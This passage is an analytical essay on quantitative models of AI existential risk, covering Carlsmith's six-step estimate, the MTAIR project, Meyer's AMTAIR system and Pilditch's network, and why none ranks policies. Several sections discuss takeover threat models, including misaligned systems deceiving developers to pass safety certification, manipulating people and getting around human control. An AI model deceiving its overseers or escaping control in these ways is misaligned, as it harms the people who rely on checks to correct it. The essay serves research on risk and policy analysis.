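Each probability assumes that the earlier answers were yes, so multiplying all six gives the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's answers gave about 5% by 2070, which he later raised. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a reader quotes him calling the estimate "highly-unstable" and saying he would probably add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the steps.

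The model has about 150 objects, but it uses only these six numbers to represent how AI could cause a catastrophe. Martin and colleagues describe no inputs for takeoff speed, a race between developers or the success of a safety agenda. Much of what they added to Carlsmith's multiplication concerns whose estimates to use and how much to trust them.

The expert numbers came from people Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve public reviews, including ones by the AI safety researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares and the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad. The forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews from 21 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), but Carlsmith added those in October 2023, too late for the model.

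The reviewers' questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities on claims it described as imprecisely operationalized, to get only a loose sense of each person's view. Nobody asked the reviewers to sort cards. Asking for rough probabilities was reasonable for a review, since a rough number is clearer than "plausible" or "unlikely". But the 2023 model's numbers came from the sort of exercise that the elicitation plan was meant to postpone until the concepts were clear.

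The reviewers' answers varied widely. One review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praises the report as clear and well-reasoned but says its 5% estimate is much too low. Other reviewers did not accept the decomposition, and the model leaves their results blank.

To represent this spread, the model fits a logit-normal distribution to the answers to each question. It converts each probability p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about 4.6 for 99%. It then draws values from a bell curve with the same variance as the reviewers' logits and converts them back to probabilities, so every draw stays between 0 and 1. The curve is centred on the median answer of the experts the user selects.

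The headline result depends heavily on these settings:

| Estimates in use | Spread added to each input | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sample slider values in the tutorial | None | 0.37% |
| Each reviewer's own answers | None | Median of 9.15% across reviewers |
| Median of all reviewers | Reviewers' spread | 10% chance that it exceeds 17%, 5% chance that it exceeds 27% |
| Median of selected reviewers | Reviewers' spread | Median below 1%, 10% chance that it exceeds 15% |
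| Carlsmith | None | 5% |
| Carlsmith | Widest level plotted | Median of about 0.75% |

### Why more uncertainty seems to lower the risk

In the last two rows, Carlsmith's best guesses stay the same and the user only becomes less sure of them, yet the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%. Froolow, a pseudonymous forum author, had found the same effect and concluded that AI risk was lower than Carlsmith's figure, but Martin and colleagues argue that the fall is an illusion.

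A simpler, invented example shows why. Six steps each have a probability of 60%, so the product is about 4.7%. Suppose the user is unsure of the 60% and thinks the right figure for each step is equally likely to be somewhat lower or higher, independently of the others.

| Possible answers for each step | Median of the product | Mean of the product | Highest possible product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
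| 40% or 80% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 26% |
| 20% or 100% | 0.8% | 4.7% | 100% |

In a typical draw from the bottom row, three steps come out at 20% and three at 100%, which gives 0.8%. A few draws give much higher results. All six steps come out at 100% in only one draw in 64 on average, but this combination contributes a third of the mean. Spreading out the answers therefore lowers the median and extends the upper end of the distribution, but leaves the mean unchanged.

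The general rule is that, for two uncertain quantities,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov(x, y), measures whether high values of x tend to go with high values of y. If the estimates are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product depends only on the means of the factors. In the published model the mean still falls very slightly, because the software holds the median of each input fixed as it adds spread, which lets the mean drift.

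A decision maker needs the mean rather than the median. Suppose a funder scores a catastrophe as −100, holds the beliefs in the bottom row and can pay 1 to halve the risk. Halving the risk prevents 2.3 points of loss on average, so the funder should pay. A funder who used the median would value the reduction at 0.4 and turn it down, ignoring the few combinations of answers in which the danger is very large.

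The illusion can also work in the opposite direction. If humanity survives only by solving six problems, each with a 60% chance of being solved, the same spread raises the median probability of catastrophe from 95.3% to 99.2%. Soares and others prefer a framing like this because many developers could each cause a disaster and a lot has to go right to prevent it. Critics reply that it gives too little weight to the possibility of muddling through, as humanity has with earlier threats. Martin and colleagues did not choose between the framings and suggested modeling each.

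Extra uncertainty does change the answer to some questions. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, and researchers use it to estimate the probability that the number is below one. Allowing a wider range of values for each factor makes very low products more common, so the chance that humans are alone goes up. For AI risk, the spread is mainly useful for judging how far new evidence might move an estimate, which helps in deciding whether to gather it.

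The defence of the mean depends on independence, and Martin and colleagues say that the covariances are probably not zero. If one hypothetical reviewer answered 90% to all six questions and another answered 10%, their overall probabilities would be 53% and 0.0001%, an average of about 27%. If the software instead drew each answer separately from a distribution with a mean of 50%, the mean of the product would be only 1.6%. People who are more worried than average about one step are likely to be more worried about others, so the model's mean could be well below the average of the reviewers' actual conclusions.

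The same assumption may help explain why half of the reviewers who gave full answers arrived at 9.15% or more, yet half of the distribution lies below 1% with spread added. Martin and colleagues read the distribution as showing the share of experts who would hold each view, but the simulated experts may combine answers that no real reviewer gave together.

### Outside views

The model also lets users discount the whole argument. An "inside view" works through the steps by which something might happen, as Carlsmith does. An "outside view" asks how similar predictions have turned out. The article considers five comparisons:

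- Humans displaced other species, and a more intelligent machine might displace humans.
- Past arguments for existential risks have often been wrong, perhaps because people underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a disaster.
- It would be surprising if this century happened to be the most important one, unless current growth is already a sign that it is.
- Forecasts made without regular feedback have a poor record.
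- Forecasters tend to overestimate how much a new technology will change.

Users condense these considerations into credences between 0 (no risk) and 1 (certain catastrophe) and choose how much weight to give each. With a weight of 3, Carlsmith's argument counts three times as much as the outside view. If a user's credence is 6% based on his argument and 2% based on the outside view, a plain weighted average is 5% at that weight and 4% at equal weights.

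The weighting also changes the estimated value of a policy. If a treaty cuts the 6% by a tenth and the user leaves the outside-view figure unchanged, the combined risk falls by 9% at a weight of 3 but by only 7.5% at equal weights. A smaller reduction makes sense if the user doubts the argument that makes the treaty look useful. But a treaty might also prevent humans from being displaced in ways Carlsmith's six steps don't cover, and then the outside-view figure should fall too.

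### Testing the claim about policies

Martin and colleagues list "estimating the value of mitigation policies" among the advantages of a model-based approach. Their example of success is Rigs-to-Reefs, a project to decide what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had argued about this for decades. A model shifted the discussion to assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which California then wrote into law.

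The AI model covers assumptions but has no options for a user to compare. The article describes no input for a policy, so a user has to guess how much a policy would change one of the six probabilities and then move that slider. The calculation that follows is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Multiplying any one of these factors by 0.9 multiplies P by 0.9. With Carlsmith's estimates, a policy that cuts one factor by 10% lowers the risk from 5% to 4.5%, whether it delays APS systems, makes alignment easier or improves the response to a disaster. The choice of factor still makes no difference under meta-uncertainty if the policy scales every possible value of one factor by 0.9, because the median and the mean of the product both fall by 10%.

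Taking 10 percentage points off a step at 30% cuts the total probability by a third, while taking 10 points off a step at 90% cuts it by only a ninth. This doesn't show that the least likely step is the best one to work on, because the model contains no evidence that the two reductions would take equal effort.

Which step looks least likely also depends on how the modeller divides the argument into steps. Martin and colleagues suggest a shorter version with three steps: when AGI arrives, how hard alignment is, and whether misaligned AGI takes over. If each of the original six steps has a probability of 60%, the steps in the shorter version have probabilities of 36%, 60% and 21.6%. Lowering the takeover step by 10 percentage points cuts the total probability by 46%, compared with 17% for any step in the longer version, although the user's beliefs are the same.

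To rank policies, the user therefore needs outside estimates of how much each policy changes every step it affects. Moving only one slider can give a badly wrong answer if the policy should also move others. Suppose deployed misaligned systems have a 40% chance of causing massive damage, and a takeover follows in 30% of those cases, so the probability of a takeover by this route is 12%. A screening programme then prevents half of the damage cases, but only crude failures that people would have contained anyway. The chance of damage falls to 20%, but the chance of a takeover given damage rises to 60%, so the probability of a takeover is still 12%. A user who adjusts only the damage slider would get 6% and wrongly conclude that the programme halves the risk.

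Even without numbers, the 2021 map showed users more options than Carlsmith's product of probabilities does, because course correction and alignment ahead of time could substitute for each other in the map. Carlsmith's product includes no such alternatives.

The 2023 model is more useful for deciding how much to spend in total. A policy that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by about 0.9 percentage points if the risk is 9.15%, the reviewers' median, but by only 0.04 points if it is 0.37%, the tutorial's estimate. Two funders who agree about what a policy does could therefore reasonably disagree by a factor of about 25 on how much to pay for it, and they can use the model to find which of the six answers they would need to discuss.

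### Objections from the PIBBSS workshop

A comment under Martin and colleagues' article describes a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Several of the fellows' objections affect how a user would enter a policy into the model.

Some of the fellows wanted to split the third step, on the difficulty of alignment, into the likelihood that somebody builds misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. Safety research mainly affects the difficulty. A rule requiring developers to test their systems could make misaligned ones less likely even if aligned ones stayed just as hard to build, and the published model has no clear place for that effect. The fellows also thought the model should cover in more detail whether developers would detect misalignment, since that affects what they deploy.

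Even if alignment is hard, careful developers might have aligned systems running before a reckless competitor releases a misaligned one, and could use them for defence. A person answering the fourth question has to average over this case and others, such as one where an early disaster has already prompted a strong response and one where a system improves too fast for anybody to react. The answer is a single number, so the effect of a policy that makes defence easier can't be separated out.

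The fourth step also treats about a trillion dollars of damage as a stage on the way to takeover. The fellows found this unnatural for several scenarios. People might hand power to a system that seems aligned and acquires its resources legally, or a system might take control through manipulation and economic pressure, with no obvious disaster beforehand. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

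Definitions were also a problem, much as expected in the elicitation plan. Most forecasts concern AGI or transformative AI, and researchers disagree about which of these would come before APS systems. The fellows therefore thought current AGI forecasts would be hard to adapt for the first step. They found "advanced capabilities" too vague and suggested separate, measurable skills such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. The order in which these arrive could matter for policy. A system that understands its situation before it can plan well might be caught trying to manipulate people, which would be a warning. One with dangerous skills but little understanding might still design and release a biological weapon.

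The fellows recommended raising the outside view's weight from the default to match that of Carlsmith's argument. They also thought his framing leaned towards optimism, but that replacing it with one in which survival depends on many successes would only introduce the opposite bias.

Finally, the model covers catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI systems, but the fellows pointed out that rapid technological or social change could end in catastrophe without any such system. The 2021 map included one such case, extreme competition. An agreement to limit that competition might prevent a catastrophe without changing any of the 2023 model's six inputs, in which case the model would show no benefit from the agreement.

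## Why the policy analysis was not finished

Neither the 2021 map nor the 2023 model can tell a funder whether to support a treaty, a testing rule or a research programme. A model needs five things to do that:

- Options: a list of choices open to a named decision maker, including doing nothing.
- Effect sizes: an estimate of how much each option would change the quantities it acts on.
- Causal connections: arrows from those quantities to the outcomes that still hold when somebody deliberately changes something.
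- An objective: a score that puts outcomes and costs on one scale.
- A ranking test: a check on how far the inputs can move before a different option comes out on top.

MTAIR included many causal connections. It also had a place for one effect size, the effect of investment on research into iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), but no figure to put there. It had none of the other three things the policy analysis needed.

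The earlier worked example can illustrate a ranking test. The funder could add 10 percentage points to either the chance that course correction works or the chance of alignment ahead of time. The first option lowered the probability of Misaligned HLMI by 7.2 points and the second by 5.4. Alignment ahead of time would rank first if the same money raised its chance by more than 13.3 points. The funder then only has to judge whether a gain that large is plausible, which is easier than estimating the exact gain.

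The starting probabilities matter too. If both gains are 10 points, course correction is the better choice whenever it was already more likely to work than alignment ahead of time. Suppose course correction's chance of working is between 20% and 60%, and the chance for alignment ahead of time is between 0% and 40%, with all values equally likely and independent. Course correction is then the better choice in seven out of eight cases.

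The team described its working conditions in posts from 2021, when it still hoped to continue. The posts are good evidence of those conditions, but it is an inference that the conditions explain why no policy comparison followed.

### Money, people and software

The project began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". Seven people from the laboratory were on the original team, and nine outside volunteers joined them. APL funded the project for one year. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism community, then supported the outside members except for Daniel Eth, whom the Future of Humanity Institute funded. Aryeh Englander had a grant from another Johns Hopkins institute. Eth, Englander and David Manheim led the project.

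The software made it harder for outsiders to help. Anyone with a Windows computer could view the model in the free version of Analytica, but could edit only small models with it. Editing the whole model required what the team called the "expensive licensed version". The team knew of ways to edit individual parts without it, but a policy node in a separate part would not have been connected to the red modules.

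The team mentioned all this in its acknowledgements and instructions, but did not give it as a reason for leaving anything out. The case that labour was the bottleneck comes from Meyer's 2025 thesis. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer estimates that turning one argument into a model took 200 to 400 expert-hours, or five to ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Meyer adds that the models began to go out of date immediately and that updating them meant rebuilding them almost completely.

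Parts of Meyer's account don't match what the team wrote. Meyer credits MTAIR with structured expert interviews and sensitivity analysis, but in 2021 the team was still planning both. Meyer also says each model could represent only one worldview, although the team had compared four people's views using the same takeoff modules. The estimate of 200 to 400 hours includes time for elicitation and validation, so it is unclear how well it describes the work on the 2021 map.

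### What automation can replace

Meyer built a system called AMTAIR to do this work automatically. *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter about it, explains how the system turns a text into a Bayesian network:

1. A large language model reads the text and writes an indented outline of its claims, with causes listed below their effects.
2. A program works out which probabilities the network needs and writes a question for each. A node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight conditional probabilities.
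3. The language model answers the questions, using the author's figures where they exist and interpreting the author's wording where they don't.
4. The software checks the outline for loops, builds the network and displays it.

People can correct the outline before any numbers go in, which is useful because the numbers are the weaker part. Carlsmith's argument has six main probabilities, but the system generated more than 100 questions about it, so the language model had to infer many of the answers. In a simpler test, the text said that people "usually" don't run a sprinkler when it rains. The system put the chance of that happening at 1%, which is much more definite than "usually".

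When a value is missing, the system spreads the probability evenly over the possibilities. Meyer calls this conservative, but it could hide the effect of a policy. If every entry in a yes-or-no node's table is 50%, the node no longer depends on its parents, and any policy that works through them will appear to have no effect.

To check the system, two people with experience in argument analysis each formalised a paper on near-term AI and existential risk by hand. They agreed almost perfectly on the structure, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. Much of the remaining evaluation describes what further tests would probably find. The later *Discussion* chapter also describes adversarial testing as future work, so the system's accuracy remains uncertain.

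*Discussion* gives an example of a causal link the system may miss. A text says that current methods might achieve alignment, but that economic incentives favour capabilities over safety, so technical solutions alone look insufficient. A human reader infers that the incentives threaten alignment. The system might record two separate claims with no arrow between them, and a policy to change the incentives would then seem to have no effect on alignment.

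If somebody can formalise a paper by hand in an afternoon, as the two people's times suggest, extracting the arguments probably took only a small part of the 200 to 400 hours spent on MTAIR. MTAIR covered far more material than one paper, but much of the remaining time must have gone into consulting experts, settling definitions and checking the result, and a faster way to read papers does not replace that work.

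#### The certification example

Meyer works through only one policy example, a rule that developers must obtain a safety certificate before they deploy an AI system. In the example, the rule lowers the probability that they deploy a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%.

The text the system analysed contained no estimate of the effect of certification. Meyer assumed that the certification rule would be 80–90% effective, by analogy with regulation in other fields. Because Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his steps, the result is little more than that assumption in another form.

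The extracted network could support a more useful analysis. In it, the probability of deployment depends on developers' incentives and on whether the AI deceives them:

| Probability of deployment | AI is deceptive | AI is not deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 90% | 75% |
| Weak incentives | 60% | 30% |

Suppose incentives are strong with probability 0.8 and the AI is deceptive with probability 0.5, independently. The chance of deployment is then 75%. Certification that blocks 85% of deployments, whether or not the AI is deceptive, lowers that to 11%. But a deceptive system may pass the tests. If certification blocks 85% of deployments of non-deceptive systems and none of deceptive ones, the chance of deployment is still 47%, and deceptive systems account for about nine-tenths of that. The network can represent this difference, but someone still has to estimate how often deceptive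 systems would pass.

AMTAIR thus supplies causal connections, at least as a text's author sees them, but not effect sizes. It could also reduce the labour needed for a ranking test. Meyer proposes running the same policy through networks extracted from different experts' writing to see whether it helps in all of them. Labour does matter for this test, because nobody is likely to build 20 networks by hand for one comparison.

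Computation was probably never the main obstacle. MTAIR's software could already recalculate results from numbers users typed in. According to Meyer, exact calculation becomes impractical beyond roughly 30 to 40 nodes, but random sampling, which the MTAIR team planned to use, can handle hundreds.

#### The cost of asking experts

A lack of resources better explains why the elicitation was unfinished. In *Conditional Trees*, a narrower exercise for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would most change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 precise forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view.

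The project ran for about a year and a half with support from Open Philanthropy, and McCaslin and colleagues name the amount of labour it required as a main limitation. A team of volunteers with small grants would have struggled to do something similar for every node in MTAIR.

The questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Informativeness here means how much forecasters expect a question's answer to change their view, with each possible answer weighted by how likely it is.

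One of the most informative questions for the experts was whether AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing their assets or preventing them from voting. The experts' average probability of extinction was 17%. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a figure in which this average rises to 31.6% if the shutout happens and falls to 14.3% if it doesn't.

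These numbers help with a ranking test because they show which uncertainties are worth resolving, but they do not measure the effect of a policy. For example, a government could prevent the warning sign by banning AI from such decisions, but the ban might do little about the dangers the sign would have revealed.

An informative question can also be about something nobody can influence, and a question about a very effective policy can be uninformative. Suppose a treaty would halve a 10% risk but has only a 2% chance of being signed. Learning whether governments sign it would change the forecast by about 0.2 percentage points on average. Learning the outcome of a 50/50 event that moves the forecast to either 12% or 8% would change it by 2 points. The second question is ten times as informative on this simple measure, but a diplomat should probably care more about the treaty.

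Ross Gruetzemacher, who had helped design MTAIR's elicitation methods, compared conditional trees with full Bayesian networks in 2022. Meyer summarises the comparison as showing that trees are simpler, while networks represent more of the dependencies between events. Those dependencies matter when a policy affects several events at once.

### The order of the work

The MTAIR team planned to compare decisions last, after the map and the elicitation, but it had finished neither. It wrote that its plans for elicitation were "very much contingent on feedback". If the feedback was positive, the team hoped to run the exercises it had designed and continue from there.

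The team also thought that the conceptual map might be more valuable than the numbers, and hoped that outside advisers and the decision makers it wanted to inform would help settle whether it was. The team had therefore considered in advance that it might stop after the map, though it did not say that this was why it published no policy comparison.

The order explains why policy was the part left undone, but not why the work didn't get that far. The team also chose that order. It could have started with one decision, such as how to divide a budget between two agendas, and modelled only what that decision required. As the earlier comparison of two imaginary agendas showed, a funder could have used even a few readiness dates and a probability distribution for when HLMI arrives.

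The team put concepts first because experts might mean different things by the same terms. But starting with a decision might have reduced this problem, because a model built around one decision has fewer terms to define.

### A map made for understanding debates

The team's elicitation was meant to clarify debates rather than settle them, and a map made for that purpose naturally focuses on disagreements. A policy model has to include everything an option would change, even if nobody disputes it. For example, everyone might agree that inspectors cannot enforce a limit on computing power without access to data centres. This point would add little to a map of disagreements, but a treaty's value could depend on it.

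In 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gave a more general version of this argument, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. To find the most effective mitigation, a modeller has to represent accurately how each intervention reduces risk. For deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release, clarity around the chosen threshold matters more. Using one model for both questions could distort the answers, so the paper recommends using several models.

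Still, the MTAIR team always intended to support decisions. Its summary report includes a sketch of the future quantitative model, which Meyer reproduces. In the sketch, a panel beside the catastrophe scenarios lists effects of investment, sensitivity analysis, what-if questions and decision approaches. The map's purpose made a policy analysis harder, but the team could still have added decision and objective nodes.

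#### Pilditch's network

A smaller network shows how much a causal structure can add. Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complex inference problems and says he is not an expert on AI, wrote *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* for a prize competition on AI forecasts. His Bayesian network connects 11 propositions, some of which he groups under means, motive and opportunity, as in a murder case. An AGI needs enough power to cause a catastrophe, misaligned goals, and a way around human control. Somebody also has to build it, and people's incentive to build and deploy it depends partly on whether they can see the danger.

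Pilditch gave every probability a range and ran the network 10,000 times for each year. The resulting chance that a misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100. He did not compare policies, and he left a ranking of the most important uncertainties to future work.

His tables allow a simple comparison, though. The central values for 2070 alone give a risk of 1.58%, close to his simulated result. The next table shows how halving any one of three probabilities changes the risk.

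| Probability that somebody halves | Change | Risk by 2070 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrounding systems would let an AGI cause a catastrophe | 20% to 10% | 0.79% | 50% |
| People cannot recognise the AGI's dangerous features | 50% to 25% | 0.90% | 43% |
| People do not understand the system they put the AGI into | 40% to 20% | 1.39% | 12% |

Unlike equal cuts to Carlsmith's factors, these three changes have different effects, because developers may build a dangerous AGI even after recognising the danger, and an AGI may get around human control even when people understand the system around it. Research on inspecting AI systems would mainly affect the second row, and better protection of power stations or military systems would affect the first.

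The order of the last two rows depends on a weakly supported number. Pilditch estimated only a 1% chance that there would be an incentive to build and deploy an AGI if people could see that it had misaligned goals and could escape their control, and he described his incentive estimates as speculative. If the figure is 30%, for instance because companies are racing, halving people's inability to recognise danger reduces the risk by 21% instead of 43%. If the figure is above about 47%, halving that inability becomes the least useful of the three changes.

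A funder would also need to know whether any grant could halve these probabilities, and how much that grant would cost. The network quantifies causal connections and makes a ranking test possible, but it includes no policy options and evaluates outcomes only by the probability of catastrophe.

#### Comparing strategies without probabilities

Sammy Martin, who wrote parts of MTAIR, later worked on *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (December 2024), which starts with policy options and compares them. The options are cooperative development, a global moratorium, and a race for strategic advantage with extensive government oversight. In comments on the analysis, Martin explained that its preferences among these strategies are conditional on knowing the difficulty of alignment and the time until transformative AI.

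A winner for each scenario is not yet a ranking for somebody who doesn't know which scenario is real. Here are some invented scores, where higher is better:

| Strategy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for advantage | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Cooperative development | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Moratorium | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The race is best if alignment is easy, and the moratorium is best if it is hard. A list of the best policy in each scenario would therefore omit cooperative development, even though it has the highest average score. With these scores, cooperative development is the right choice whenever the probability that alignment is hard is between 25% and 60%.

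Martin agreed that full probability distributions would probably favour a moratorium more than the conditional analysis did, especially for people who expect alignment to be hard or timelines to be short. He also warned that a partly successful moratorium could be the worst result if alignment is feasible, since careful developers would lose the chance to build defences. Each score for the moratorium should therefore be an average over the cases where it holds and those where it fails.

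Martin had the policy options that MTAIR lacked, but ranking them under uncertainty would have required the kind of probabilities MTAIR was supposed to provide. This suggests the two kinds of work could have been combined, but it does not explain why MTAIR stopped where it did.

### Effects that nobody had estimated

Many safety agendas lacked clear theories of change. They also lacked effect sizes, which are estimates of how much difference extra resources would make. If nobody had worked out these estimates, more modelling staff could not have found them in the literature.

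The team said the safety part of its map was incomplete partly because of such gaps. Applying this explanation to governance choices is an inference, but the later projects support it. Meyer and Pilditch both had working networks but still had to guess the numbers that mattered most for policy. Meyer had to assume how well certification would work, and Pilditch had to fill in how developers would respond to danger.

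The research organisation SaferAI has tried to estimate such numbers for AI misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, whose authors include SaferAI staff, describes the method. Modellers choose a specific scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and use historical data to estimate the harm it causes without AI. They then ask experts how an AI system's benchmark score would change each part of the estimate. The cyberattack models cover the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

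With invented numbers, suppose 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, and a successful attack causes $1 million in damage. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The expected damage per year is

100 × 2 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) × $1 million = $20 million

If AI raises the second probability to 0.6, the expected damage rises to $30 million. A safeguard that lowers that probability to 0.45 reduces the expected damage to $22.5 million, so it is worth up to $7.5 million a year. This gives a decision maker an objective measured in money and a way to estimate effects from evidence, both of which MTAIR lacked.

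The same method is much harder to apply to MTAIR's outcomes. There is no historical data on AI takeovers, and no standard list of steps leading to loss of control like the one for cyberattacks. Even for cyberattacks, such a model usually describes a single point in time. If a safeguard blocks the second step, attackers may find another way in, which would make the real benefit smaller than $7.5 million.

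The estimates are also unlikely to be independent. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. A model with 5 uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with 100 has 4,950. Most current models assume independence, partly because estimating so many relationships is impractical. MTAIR would have had this problem on a large scale.

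Missing inputs are probably the main reason MTAIR could not have produced a policy ranking that deserved much confidence. The team could still have published a rough ranking using placeholder numbers, since Pilditch and Meyer both published results that way. Its decision to put concepts before numbers, together with limited time and money, more likely explains why it did not.

Even good inputs would not have been enough to finish the analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that sensitivity tests can show results to be very unstable, with conclusions changing across the plausible range of inputs. Modellers also can't check predictions of AI catastrophe against past cases, as they can with floods. They can test single parts of a model, for example by measuring how much access to an AI system improves novices' performance on a hacking task. But new AI systems can soon make such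 results obsolete, so somebody has to keep updating the model. The workshop's participants worried that even in 2026 the field had too few resources to keep up.
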